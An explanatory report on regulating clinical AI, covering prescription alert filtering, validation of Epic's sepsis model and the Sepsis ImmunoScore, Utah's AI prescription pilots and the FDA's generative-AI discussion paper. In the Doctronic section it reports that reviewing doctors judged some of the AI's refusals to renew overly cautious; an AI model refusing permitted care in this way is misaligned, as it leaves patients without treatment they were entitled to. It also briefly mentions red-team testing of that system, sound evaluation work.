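Developers have tried using AI to produce fewer and better alerts. In 2019, Gad Segal and colleagues reported on a machine learning system at an Israeli hospital that looked for prescriptions unusual for the type of patient, instead of using only a list of known interactions. It raised alerts on 0.4% of medication orders. Reviewers judged 85% of the alerts clinically valid, and 43% led to a change in the patient's orders. Doctors usually respond to a smaller share of conventional alerts, but the study was not a randomized trial and could not show that fewer patients came to harm.

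Jasmine Ong and colleagues tested a language model as a prescription checker in 2025, using written cases from 16 specialties with errors planted in them. Pharmacists using the model were 61% accurate, the best result in the study. For errors that could cause serious harm, they were about one and a half times as accurate as pharmacists working alone. The model seems useful as an aid, but pharmacists using it still made many mistakes, and they may be more attentive when reviewing test cases than on an ordinary shift.

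The fourth criterion does not address the filtering of alerts well. A doctor can review the basis for an alert on her screen, but not for one that the AI has suppressed. If the software wrongly hid the warfarin warning, she would have no reason to look for it. This is the second kind of automation bias the FDA describes, failing to act because no prompt appeared. A hospital using such a filter would need to record the suppressed alerts as well as the displayed ones and have a pharmacist check a sample.

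### Do clinicians review the basis for an alert?

The fourth criterion concerns what the maker intends the clinician to be able to do. The FDA says developers may sometimes need usability testing to find out whether their design meets it. Such a test can show whether a doctor understands the explanation when asked to read it, but not whether she would open it during a busy clinic.

For a 2011 study, Melissa Baysari and colleagues followed doctors on ward rounds at an Australian hospital. Nearly half of the electronic prescriptions triggered an alert, but the doctors read only about 17% of the alerts and changed no prescriptions because of them. Junior doctors typically entered orders that senior doctors had already decided on, so the alerts often reached someone who had not chosen the drug. The study is old and covered only one hospital, but many hospitals still divide the work this way.

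A doctor who dismisses an alert without reading it may be right to do so, because she may have seen the same warning dozens of times and know its basis well. She is less likely to know the basis of a new risk score, since it differs from patient to patient.

The FDA's main concern is that clinicians will trust software too much, but with interaction alerts the more common failure is ignoring them. Either way, the clinician can act without examining the software's reasons, so the chance to review them offers little protection unless clinicians take it. Hospitals could look for evidence of review by logging whether the clinician opened the explanation, how long the alert stayed on the screen, and whether the order changed. The reason a clinician selects for an override is less reliable evidence, since she may pick the first one on the list to close the window.

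## Sepsis warnings: two products, one reviewed by the regulator

Under the FDA's guidance, software that supports urgent decisions is a medical device. The Epic Sepsis Model nevertheless reached hundreds of US hospitals without FDA authorization, as part of the health record software they already used. The Sepsis ImmunoScore, a later product from Prenosis with a similar purpose, went through the FDA's De Novo review in 2024.

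### Why the onset of sepsis is hard to define

Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It accounts for about a third of US hospital deaths, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), and its early symptoms are vague. Doctors try to start antibiotics quickly. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, cite research linking each hour of delay to a 4% increase in mortality. Other studies found no such link, according to *Systematic Review on the Effects of Prompt Antibiotic Treatment on Survival*, so it is uncertain how much an hour's warning helps patients.

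No single test shows when sepsis begins, so researchers apply rules to the health record afterwards. Under Sepsis-3, the definition most common in research, a patient must show signs of failing organs around the time of a suspected infection. An infection counts as suspected if a clinician ordered both antibiotics and a culture, a test for microbes in blood or another body fluid. A patient whose sepsis nobody recognized or treated therefore counts as not having had it.

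Dutta and colleagues applied three official definitions to the same 198,494 hospital visits. Depending on the definition, sepsis occurred in 2.9%, 1.2% or 2.0% of visits, and the median onset was 4.1, 5.8 or 1.7 hours after arrival. For a typical patient, a warning three hours after arrival would come before onset under two definitions and after it under the third.

### The 2021 test of the Epic Sepsis Model

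Epic released the first version of its sepsis prediction model in 2018. Every 15 minutes, the model calculates a risk score from a weighted sum of items in the patient's record, and it alerts staff if the score passes a threshold that the hospital sets. By 2021, 170 Epic customers were using it, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

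That year Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published what they described as the first independent validation. It covered 27,697 adults and 38,455 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019, of which 2,552 (7%) involved sepsis. They evaluated the model by its AUROC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63.

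At the threshold the hospital used, the model raised alerts in 18% of stays. It still missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Clinicians had already given timely antibiotics to most of the septic patients it flagged. An alert might have helped the other 183, who made up 7% of all sepsis cases.

Epic replied that the researchers had used a "hypothetical" configuration without the tuning needed before real use, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Epic said the low threshold suited a rapid response team that wanted to check many patients, while a higher one would give ward doctors and nurses fewer false alarms. But a higher threshold would have missed even more cases, and it could not have changed the AUROC, which is calculated across all thresholds.

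Epic also said that doctors might otherwise have missed the 183 patients. Finding them is a real potential benefit, but staff would have had to assess about 38 flagged patients for each one found.

Part of the gap between the two sets of results came from how Epic developed the model. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh explained that Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated onset from when a clinician intervened. He said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but its definition was not the one that mattered to patients. A model built this way learns to predict when doctors will recognize sepsis, but it is meant to help when doctors don't recognize it.

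### When treatment makes a warning look better

Suppose a doctor suspects pneumonia in a feverish man at 2 p.m. and orders a blood culture and antibiotics. The first version of Epic's model used antibiotics as an input, so the man's score might rise at 2:15 and trigger an alert. At 5 p.m. his kidneys begin to fail, and he meets the definition of sepsis. An evaluation that dates onset to 5 p.m. would count the alert as almost three hours' warning, even though the doctor had already ordered treatment.

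A later Michigan study measured how much this matters, using the scores of 77,000 hospitalized adults. With scores from the whole stay, the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 87% of the time. This fell to 62% with only the scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53%, barely better than chance, with only those from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The model's scores apparently reflected doctors' existing suspicions of sepsis.

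An alert can also change whether a patient is counted as having sepsis. If it prompts a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics for someone whose organs are failing for another reason, that patient now meets the Sepsis-3 definition. Conversely, a correct warning counts as a false alarm if it leads to treatment that prevents organ failure. Hospitals can avoid both errors by first running the model silently, with its scores hidden from clinicians.

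### Version 2

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines many decision trees, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems that had each tuned it locally. The new version's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same patients. When they counted only scores from before clinicians first showed signs of suspecting sepsis, the new version's AUROC was 0.80 to 0.90.

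Dutta and colleagues, who ran version 2 silently at Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts, also found little or no drop in AUROC when they excluded scores recorded after the first order for a blood culture or intravenous antibiotics. But excluding scores recorded after the first lactate test, another early sign that doctors suspect sepsis, lowered the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75. Version 2 therefore seems to depend much less on doctors' suspicions than the first version did, though it may still depend on them to some extent.

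False alarms remain common. With thresholds set to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of the patients flagged in the four-system study had sepsis. Staff would have to respond to 21 to 35 alerts to find one case that would begin within the next 12 hours. Without a blood count, the model is also unreliable in a patient's first hour, so Wong and colleagues left out patients who met the sepsis criteria during that hour. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. A threshold that catches 60% of the remaining cases therefore catches only about 42% of the total there, although clinicians probably needed no warning about many of the patients who were already so ill on arrival.

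The usual way of scoring these models can hide false alarms. Many studies judge the model only by one high score shortly before sepsis begins, so a false alert on Monday does not count as an error if the patient develops sepsis on Wednesday. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with one that judges predictions throughout the stay. In 31,951 hospital stays at Tufts Medicine, the AUROC was 0.86 by the first method and 0.62 by the second, and the number of false alerts for each true one rose from 6 to 24.

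Tufts had not tuned the model locally, which may partly explain the weak result. Wong and colleagues also evaluated individual predictions and found AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.85 for sepsis within 12 hours.

Wong and colleagues recommend silencing repeat alerts, for example for eight hours, to reduce the burden on staff. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated this, the AUROC fell to 0.53, probably because an early false alert silenced a later correct one. A hospital should therefore test its silencing rule along with the model.

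### Local validation

The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. With Emory's setting, Michigan would have missed many more patients. The model did better at the two health systems that included community or safety-net hospitals than at the two specialist referral centers, whose patients have more complicated illnesses. The first version's accuracy also varied across nine hospitals, according to Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

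A sound local test would run the model silently for several months, as Mass General Brigham did. The hospital would choose a definition of sepsis, check the scores from before the first sign that clinicians suspected it, and count how many alerts each nurse or doctor would get. It would then set a threshold and repeat the test after any update. This requires staff who can analyze the data, and an editorial published with the 2021 study argued that hospitals should employ them. Wong and colleagues write that health systems commonly install such tools without testing them locally. As of August 2025, more than 100 organizations were still using the first version.

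Local tuning also complicates any later investigation. Version 2 at one hospital may score the same patient differently from version 2 at another, so an audit trail also has to identify the local model. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds*) that each organization chooses its own alert threshold. If an alert never fires because the threshold was too high, the hospital would have to explain that choice.

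### The Sepsis ImmunoScore

Epic's model monitors every patient continuously, while the ImmunoScore works more like a blood test that a doctor orders once. The FDA (2024) order says the ImmunoScore is intended for patients in an emergency department or hospital whose clinicians already suspect sepsis and have ordered a blood culture. It estimates the risk that the patient has sepsis or will develop it within 24 hours. Clinicians must combine the result with other findings and may not use it as "the sole basis to determine the presence of sepsis".

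The software takes up to 22 inputs, namely age, six vital signs and 15 blood measurements. Hospitals do not routinely measure two of the blood markers, procalcitonin and C-reactive protein. Twelve inputs are compulsory, and the software estimates any others that are missing. If the compulsory ones are not available within three and a half hours, it gives no result. The screen shows which inputs raised or lowered the score and which were unavailable.

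The FDA's decision summary, available in Innolitics' *Sepsis ImmunoScore*, describes a validation study of 746 adults at three hospitals that had not supplied training data. Three physicians reviewed each patient's chart, without seeing the score, to decide whether sepsis had occurred. The AUROC was 0.81 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 0.86), above the target of 0.75. The results by risk band cover 698 patients:

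| Band (score) | Label shown to the user | Patients | Had or developed sepsis within 24 hours | Died in hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (under 12.2) | Sepsis unlikely | 232 | 7 (3%) | 0 |
| Medium (12.2 to 30.6) | Sepsis possible | 157 | 20 (13%) | 3 |
| High (30.6 to 87.2) | Sepsis likely | 276 | 101 (37%) | 24 |
| Very high (87.2 and over) | Sepsis very likely | 33 | 23 (70%) | 6 |

The bands clearly separate patients by risk, but the wording for the high band is misleading, since nearly two thirds of the patients in it did not have sepsis. The FDA was also concerned about the seven septic patients in the low band, because a reassuring score might have delayed their treatment. It accepted the risk partly because septic patients in the two lower bands tended to be less ill than other septic patients.

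In 99 of the 151 sepsis cases, sepsis began before the score was ready. The product is therefore mostly a diagnostic aid, and the evidence that it predicts sepsis comes from the other 52 cases. Among patients in the high band who did not already have sepsis when the score was ready, only 14% went on to develop it.

The ImmunoScore's AUROC of 0.81 is lower than those Wong and colleagues found for version 2 of Epic's model, but this does not show that it is the worse product, because the two were tested on different kinds of patients. Giving low scores to patients who are easy to rule out, such as someone with a sprained ankle, raises the AUROC of Epic's model, while the ImmunoScore is used on patients whom doctors already suspect of having sepsis. When Dutta and colleagues looked only at patients admitted through the emergency department, the AUROC of Epic's model fell from 0.89 to 0.75. Nobody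 appears to have published a comparison of the two products on the same patients.

### Why only one went through review

According to MedTech Dive, hospitals were already using sepsis tools without FDA review when the agency stated in 2022 that software giving a risk score for a specific condition was a device. Epic's model was widespread by then. Prenosis applied to the FDA in May 2023 with a new product that had no predicate, so De Novo was the natural route.

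A sepsis alert that calls for treatment within hours probably still counts as a device under the looser 2026 guidance, because the decision is urgent. The FDA does not appear to have acted publicly against Epic on that basis.

The regulator's review gave the ImmunoScore a fixed intended use and made its test results public. A summary of more than 30 pages lists its risk bands, its errors and the makeup of the group it was tested on. Epic says its customers can see its model's formula and accuracy figures, but less information is available to outsiders. Wong and colleagues had to cite a Microsoft Teams meeting with two Epic employees for the company's accuracy figures on version 2.

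The FDA also imposed duties on makers of sepsis devices that apply after sale, which its special controls for triage software do not include. The maker must have a plan to monitor the device's performance in real use, find the causes of any change and tell users how well it currently performs. This monitoring could reveal a general decline in accuracy, but the order does not require a record of what clinicians did after each score. The ImmunoScore stores its score and input values and notes which values it estimated. An investigator would still have to match these with the clinicians' orders in the patient's health record.

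The FDA did not require Prenosis to prove that its product saves lives or speeds up treatment. Prenosis tested it on stored data, so no doctor in the study acted on a score. The unreviewed product now has far more independent evidence, from hundreds of thousands of hospital visits, but most of that evidence came after hospitals had started using the product.

### Trials that measured outcomes

The largest trial described here, SCREEN, tested a simple rule instead of AI. The system alerted a nurse and a doctor when a patient met at least two of three warning criteria. According to NEJM Journal Watch, the trial covered 60,000 adults on 45 hospital wards between 2019 and 2021 and used a stepped-wedge design, like the Houston stroke trial. The trial's five hospitals, all in Saudi Arabia, had significantly lower 90-day in-hospital mortality with the alerts than without them, according to Patient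 Safety Learning's *Electronic sepsis screening among patients admitted to hospital wards* (2024).

Sensible Medicine's *Sepsis screening decreases mortality* criticizes the trial's report for not discussing whether the absolute reduction was large enough to matter to patients. The trial's overlap with the COVID-19 pandemic also makes comparisons over time harder. The trial is still the best evidence here that a sepsis alert can reduce deaths, and its alert required no machine learning.

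*Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration*, by Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues, describes a smaller randomized trial of the first version of Epic's sepsis model in the emergency department of MetroHealth, a public hospital system in Cleveland. Doctors and pharmacists saw the alerts for 285 patients, and alerts for another 313 were silenced, according to ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics*. Patients in the alert group got antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of the hospital.

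The Michigan and MetroHealth results are compatible. A score with mediocre accuracy can still help if it prompts a pharmacist to speed up antibiotics, and Tarabichi argued that testing the score in isolation did not reflect real use. But MetroHealth ended the trial early because the workflow seemed effective, according to Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, and trials stopped early for this reason tend to overstate the benefit.

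Faster or better care does not always measurably reduce deaths. *Effect of Automated Real-Time Feedback on Early-Sepsis Care* reports a randomized trial of paging alerts in which 22.7% of patients in the alert group and 17.1% in the control group received the full recommended care. Mortality was 8.4% in the alert group and 8.3% in the control group, though the trial was too small to rule out a modest effect. Doctors stopped antibiotics early in about a third of patients in both groups, which suggests that many people treated for suspected sepsis did not need the full course.

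Studies without random assignment report larger benefits. Patients whose care teams confirmed an alert from the TREWS system within three hours had 18.7% lower mortality than those whose teams responded later. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* points out that teams may respond faster on better-staffed shifts or when an infection is obvious, and both could affect survival. A before-and-after study of Epic's first version found 44% lower odds of death from sepsis in the hospital, but Dutta and colleagues warn that greater awareness may have led doctors to diagnose milder cases.

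None of these trials tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model or the ImmunoScore. A hospital with version 2 could run its own stepped-wedge trial, comparing deaths and antibiotic use on wards with and without the alerts.

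## Utah's prescribing pilots and the FDA's ideas for generative AI

In Utah, several companies are testing AI that carries out part of a patient's treatment itself, rather than leaving treatment to a clinician as a sepsis alert does. Doctronic's system renews existing prescriptions for nearly 200 common drugs. Nolla Health began a pilot in October 2026 in which AI issues new prescriptions for acne. The state allowed both pilots by waiving some of its rules. The FDA has not decided how to regulate medical devices built on generative AI, which produces new text or images, but in August 2026 it published a discussion paper with some ideas.

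### How the state waived its rules

State and federal laws technically do not let AI programs handle prescriptions, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Utah officials waived those restrictions for Doctronic, and the FDA has signaled it does not plan to intervene.

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, grants the waivers. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office can adjust how a rule applies to one AI product for a limited, supervised period, but only with the agreement of the agency that regulates the field. For prescriptions, that agency is the state's Division of Professional Licensing.

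*Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026) sets out Doctronic's terms. Despite its title, the parties signed it in October 2025. The division promises not to act against the company for unlawful conduct, such as practicing without a license, when its AI authorizes a renewal. It also will not discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal if the doctor had no direct contact with the patient. The waiver lasts 12 months and can be extended once by up to 12 more, but the state can end it at any time. It does not affect lawsuits by injured patients.

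### Doctronic's renewals

A woman might need to renew a prescription for lisinopril, a blood pressure drug. She creates an account, proves her identity and photographs the pill bottle. The AI matches the label to her name and checks Surescripts, a national network for electronic prescriptions, for more recent prescriptions. It then asks why she takes the drug, whether it is working and what else she takes. It also asks about side effects, allergies, recent illness and blood tests. If a renewal fits clinical guidelines, the system sends the pharmacy a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, labelled as coming from an AI. The patient pays $4, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*.

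The system may not start a new drug, change a treatment or renew a controlled substance. The company also excluded all injectable drugs, its co-founder Matt Pavelle said in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The drugs it may renew include the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, which can cause serious bleeding, and flecainide, a heart rhythm drug that can itself cause dangerous rhythms.

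A case goes to a Utah-licensed doctor if it falls outside the guidelines, if the information conflicts, or if Surescripts shows a different dose. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor at any point. After a limited number of renewals, the patient needs an appointment with a clinician.

The AI depends heavily on what patients tell it. It cannot measure the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril, although a pharmacist can, as an article in Drug Topics (2026) points out. In May the state considered making access to the patient's health record a condition of the pilot. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) weighed the advantages of access against the information doctors routinely have when they renew prescriptions. The comparison is sensible because doctors often renew a prescription without speaking to the patient. But a patient's regular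 doctor can usually look up her last kidney test, while the AI has to ask her about it.

Every month, Doctronic must report how many requests its AI accepted and denied, how often reviewing doctors agreed, and what users complained about. It must also report any harm it learns a renewal has caused. The company promised to log every decision point in the system, which goes further than the FDA's special controls for triage software.

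The agreement has two gaps that could matter in a later investigation. It exempts the AI from a telehealth rule that requires providers to keep medical records and make them available to patients. It also does not require Doctronic to record the model version, even though the company plans to use clinical outcomes to train the AI further.

### The first five months

The agreement sets out three phases of review. Doctors approve every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they review every decision afterwards. From then on, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

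Other accounts differ from the signed plan. Dinsmore describes advance review of the first 250 renewals in each drug class, and Fierce Healthcare describes a 10% sample in phase two. The state can amend the plan in writing, so practice may no longer match the signed version. Counting renewals separately for each drug class would help explain why Doctronic was still in phase one about seven months after the launch. In January, its founders told Fortune (2026) that tens of thousands of patients could use the system in its first year.

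Doctronic's results for the first five months came out in May. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the doctor asked for more information and a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two doctors found the renewal appropriate 97% of the time.

That last figure is generous because it requires approval from only one of the two doctors. Even so, both doctors questioned about 3% of the AI's renewals. At that rate, an AI acting alone would issue roughly 200 doubtful renewals for every 10,000 requests. Most might do no harm. But the reviewers worked for Doctronic, and because they were checking recommendations the AI had already made, automation bias could have raised their rate of agreement. The state has started an independent review.

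The AI declined to renew in the remaining 28% of cases. Reviewing doctors agreed with 69% of those decisions and called the rest overly cautious. Adam Oskowitz, the other co-founder, said the company could tune the system to approve more. This would spare some patients an unnecessary wait, but it would probably also approve more doubtful renewals. The system that later acted alone would also differ slightly from the one doctors had checked.

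After about three months, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated cases where doctors and the AI disagreed as posing a minor-to-moderate risk at most. An outside team that deliberately tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of any benefit.

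### Nolla Health's acne prescriptions

Unlike an AI that renews prescriptions a clinician has already written, Nolla's AI assesses the patient's skin problem and chooses the treatment itself, without a doctor's visit. In exchange, the state allows it far fewer drugs. The one-year pilot covers only creams and gels applied to the skin (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*). This excludes isotretinoin, a powerful oral acne drug that can cause severe birth defects.

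*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of physician review. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it takes effect. Physicians then review every decision after the fact up to the 500th patient. After that, they check a sample each week. The service starts at $4.99 a month.

A doctor sees each of the first 100 patients, so handing patients over to a doctor matters most after that. The AI has to recognize when a patient might not have acne. Rosacea, for example, can look similar but may need different treatment.

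The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) covers the waiver for Nolla, whose legal name is Magic Health. The waiver applies only to the services in the company's proposal, and Nolla may not sell patients' data. The agreement also provides for reports to the state and for state-vetted outside auditors to validate the results statistically. Doctronic's agreement has no comparable role for auditors. Nolla does not appear to have published any results yet.

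### What a sample of prescriptions can detect

Checking a sample of prescriptions tends to catch common errors but miss rare ones. If a share *p* of prescriptions contains a particular error, the chance that *n* randomly chosen prescriptions include at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table gives that chance for three error rates, assuming one prescription per patient and using an invented weekly sample of 50.

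| Prescriptions checked | Error in 1 of 100 | Error in 1 of 1,000 | Error in 1 of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (one weekly sample) | 39% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 100 (Nolla's first stage) | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 500 (Nolla's first two stages) | 99% | 39% | 5% |
| 1,250 (Doctronic's first two phases) | Over 99% | 71% | 12% |

An error that affects one patient in 1,000 would probably not appear among Nolla's first 500 patients. Even if doctors found no errors in those 500, the true rate could plausibly be as high as one in 170.

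A doctor checking a weekly sample would take a long time to find such an error. If Nolla issued 1,000 prescriptions a week and the doctor checked 50, the error would affect about one patient a week, but the doctor would take about 20 weeks on average to come across it. By then, about 20 patients would have received a wrong prescription. A sudden fault is easier to catch. If a software update introduced errors into one prescription in 20, the next weekly sample would have a 92% chance of including a bad one.

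These figures assume that the doctor recognizes every error in the sample, which is optimistic. A reviewer can see that the AI failed to ask about pregnancy, but not that the patient gave a wrong answer. A better design would also check every prescription with a known risk factor, such as a possible pregnancy, and message patients a few weeks later to follow up.

### Insurance and the right to sue

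When the pilot began, Doctronic said it had obtained malpractice insurance covering the AI system. A Doctronic physician remains the named prescriber, and the company and its physicians are liable for the renewals, according to Drug Topics. The state's agreement requires Doctronic to have enough "financial resources" to use the technology responsibly, but does not require insurance or set a minimum amount of cover.

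It is unclear whether Nolla has a similar policy. Unlike Doctronic's agreement, Nolla's bars the company from using its terms of service to exclude or limit its liability for physical, medical or legal harm caused by the AI's output. The state reviews those terms before launch. The maker of the diabetic eye test, by contrast, could accept liability in public and then cap it in a contract.

Patients harmed by an AI's error still need someone who can compensate them. The Cicero Institute, a think tank, has proposed a model law that would license AI as a type of health care provider and require insurance equivalent to a doctor's malpractice cover, plus a bond. Its *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) describes this as regulating the service instead of the code. The insurance and bond would fill the gap in the Utah agreements if they were large enough to cover an error repeated across many patients.

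### The medical board's objections

On April 20, 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. In their letter, the members argued that every refill requires clinical judgment, because a doctor may need to adjust the dose or may notice a side effect or a new interaction. Without that reassessment, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

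The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) pointed out that a doctor was still approving every renewal and that the AI had to ask about the matters the board had raised. Several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch, and the state could cancel it if it missed its safety benchmarks. State officials also reminded the board that its role was advisory and complained that it had written the letter outside a public meeting. The two sides have since set up a joint working group, according to Fierce Healthcare.

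The state had a good answer for phase one, but the board was mainly concerned about renewals that no doctor assesses, which the later phases are designed to allow. The board compared the AI with a careful doctor who reconsiders the treatment at every refill, which many doctors don't do. The useful comparison is between patient outcomes after AI renewals and after ordinary ones, and nobody has published it. Other critics also object to the state's method, including Bressman (2026), who called it a flawed regulatory playbook in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*.

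Utah is now drafting permanent rules. On November 24 the AI office posted a proposal for the 2027 legislative session, which Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes. It would sort clinical AI into three classes:

- An assistive system takes no clinical action until a licensed provider decides.
- A directive system follows a protocol approved in advance and acts first, and a provider reviews the action later.
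- An integrated autonomous system makes diagnoses or treatment decisions, including prescriptions, that get no "meaningful review".

The draft counts a review as meaningful only if a provider assesses each output for the specific patient before the patient receives it. Doctronic's system would apparently be assistive in phase one. Its classification in phase three is less clear, because checking 5% to 10% of renewals afterwards is not meaningful review by this definition. Under the draft, a company would be accountable as a provider and could not use the law as a defense against malpractice claims.

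### The FDA's two axes

On August 18, 2026, the FDA's device center released its discussion paper on generative AI. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) lists risks that concern the agency, including invented information, unclear limits on a product's intended use and performance that worsens over time.

The paper suggests judging risk on two axes, how independently a function acts and how serious the consequence of relying on a wrong output would be, from limited to severe. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, lists four levels of independence: non-directive, action-directing, action-taking with a professional's supervision, and fully autonomous. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that the FDA treats this "directiveness" as a continuum, so a function can fall between two levels.

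The product placements in this table are only a plausible reading of the axes and do not come from the FDA. The first two products need not use generative AI.

| Function | How independently it acts | Consequence of relying on a wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| Stroke triage alert | Between non-directive and action-directing: it tells a specialist to look at a scan now | Severe, if staff treat the lack of an alert as reassurance |
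| Drug interaction check | Non-directive if it reports a risk, action-directing if it recommends another drug | Limited to severe, depending on the drugs |
| Doctronic's renewals | Action-directing in phase one, action-taking under supervision in phase two, close to autonomous in phase three | Limited for an allergy pill, severe for a blood thinner |
| Nolla's acne prescriptions | The same progression, after 100 and then 500 patients | Mostly limited, such as irritated skin or a delayed diagnosis |

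Doctronic's and Nolla's systems both move along the first axis as doctors review less, even if the software stays the same. The FDA would therefore need to know how a clinic supervises a product as well as what the product does. Doctronic is hard to place on the second axis because a single approval covers drugs with very different dangers. Nolla's worst likely outcome is much easier to predict because its list of drugs is short.

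Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA's paper does not explain which generative AI functions are medical devices. It also does not connect positions on the grid to the existing risk classes or to particular amounts of evidence. An interaction check that meets the January 2026 guidance on decision support would remain outside device law, wherever it sat on the grid.

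### Competency, monitoring and model files

A generative model has too many possible inputs and outputs for its maker to test them all. The FDA suggests competency assessment, which draws on how doctors train, take exams, practice under supervision and face periodic re-evaluation.

The evaluation the FDA is considering has two parts. Benchmarking puts the device through reusable tests of its clinical knowledge, analysis and safety. Clinical confirmation then tests how it handles real or realistic patients. A maker might run the device on past cases, or run it silently alongside normal care, as Mass General Brigham did with Epic's sepsis model. It could also use actors playing patients, or studies that follow real patients over time. The FDA would assess the finished product as people will use it, not just the underlying model, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating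 GenAI devices*.

Doctronic's application to Utah shows why an AI should be tested on the task it will perform. The company cited a study of 500 urgent-care visits in which its AI and the clinician reached the same top diagnosis in 81% of cases and compatible treatment plans in 99.2%. Both of the company's founders were among the study's authors. The study concerned new complaints, but the pilot is about deciding whether a long-term drug is still safe and useful, so phase one of the pilot was a much more relevant test.

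The FDA also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale if the product is monitored more closely afterwards. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* describes possible monitoring methods. A maker could repeat the original benchmarks, have independent clinicians review samples of real use, and watch for gradual changes in performance. The FDA asked whether other AI agents could do some of the supervision.

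Innolitics, which advises device companies, likes this exchange because it would save makers time and money while giving the FDA more evidence. Lenz is more doubtful, noting that the device center has suggested similar trade-offs before but has been reluctant to make them, and that some of the monitoring might require new legal powers. Judging by the sampling figures above, monitoring is a good substitute for earlier evidence when errors are common or performance declines, but rare and serious errors would reach many patients before a sample revealed them.

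Many device makers will build on another company's foundation model and may not know how it works. The FDA's idea is a voluntary master file, in which the model's developer would give the agency confidential information about the model. Device makers could then refer to the file in their own applications with the developer's permission. In MedTech Dive, the lawyer Brigid Bondoc compared this to drug regulation, where the maker of a gel capsule can disclose its ingredients to the FDA without revealing them to the drug company. The arrangement would protect trade secrets, but developers could decline to take part, and a file would help only while it described the model in use.

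FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that it "does not represent draft or final guidance" and that it does not address whether the agency already has the legal authority for the ideas it describes. Formal rules could be years away. Covington notes that the FDA issued its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and key guidance only years later.

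### Disagreements over the paper

The FDA received more than 500 comments offering competing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. One dispute is over how far the grid should be used to make regulatory decisions. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation, supports using the two axes to plan safety measures and evidence, but opposes making them a new classification system that would determine a product's route to market. It also fears that small differences in wording could move a product across a line and sharply increase its obligations, which would tempt companies to design products to avoid crossing it.

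The Chamber's complaint that the categories are vague is fair, although the Chamber has a commercial interest in lighter obligations. The FDA acknowledges that adding "talk to your doctor" does not make an output less directive, but it has not said what would, and two makers could easily describe the same chatbot differently.

The Chamber also dislikes the word "competency" because it suggests a general ability like a doctor's. The Chamber wants tests of defined tasks, such as recognizing when a patient needs urgent care. The difference may be smaller than it sounds, since the FDA also ties its assessment to the intended use. Lenz thinks the two parts of competency assessment are essentially the testing that device makers already do, under new names.

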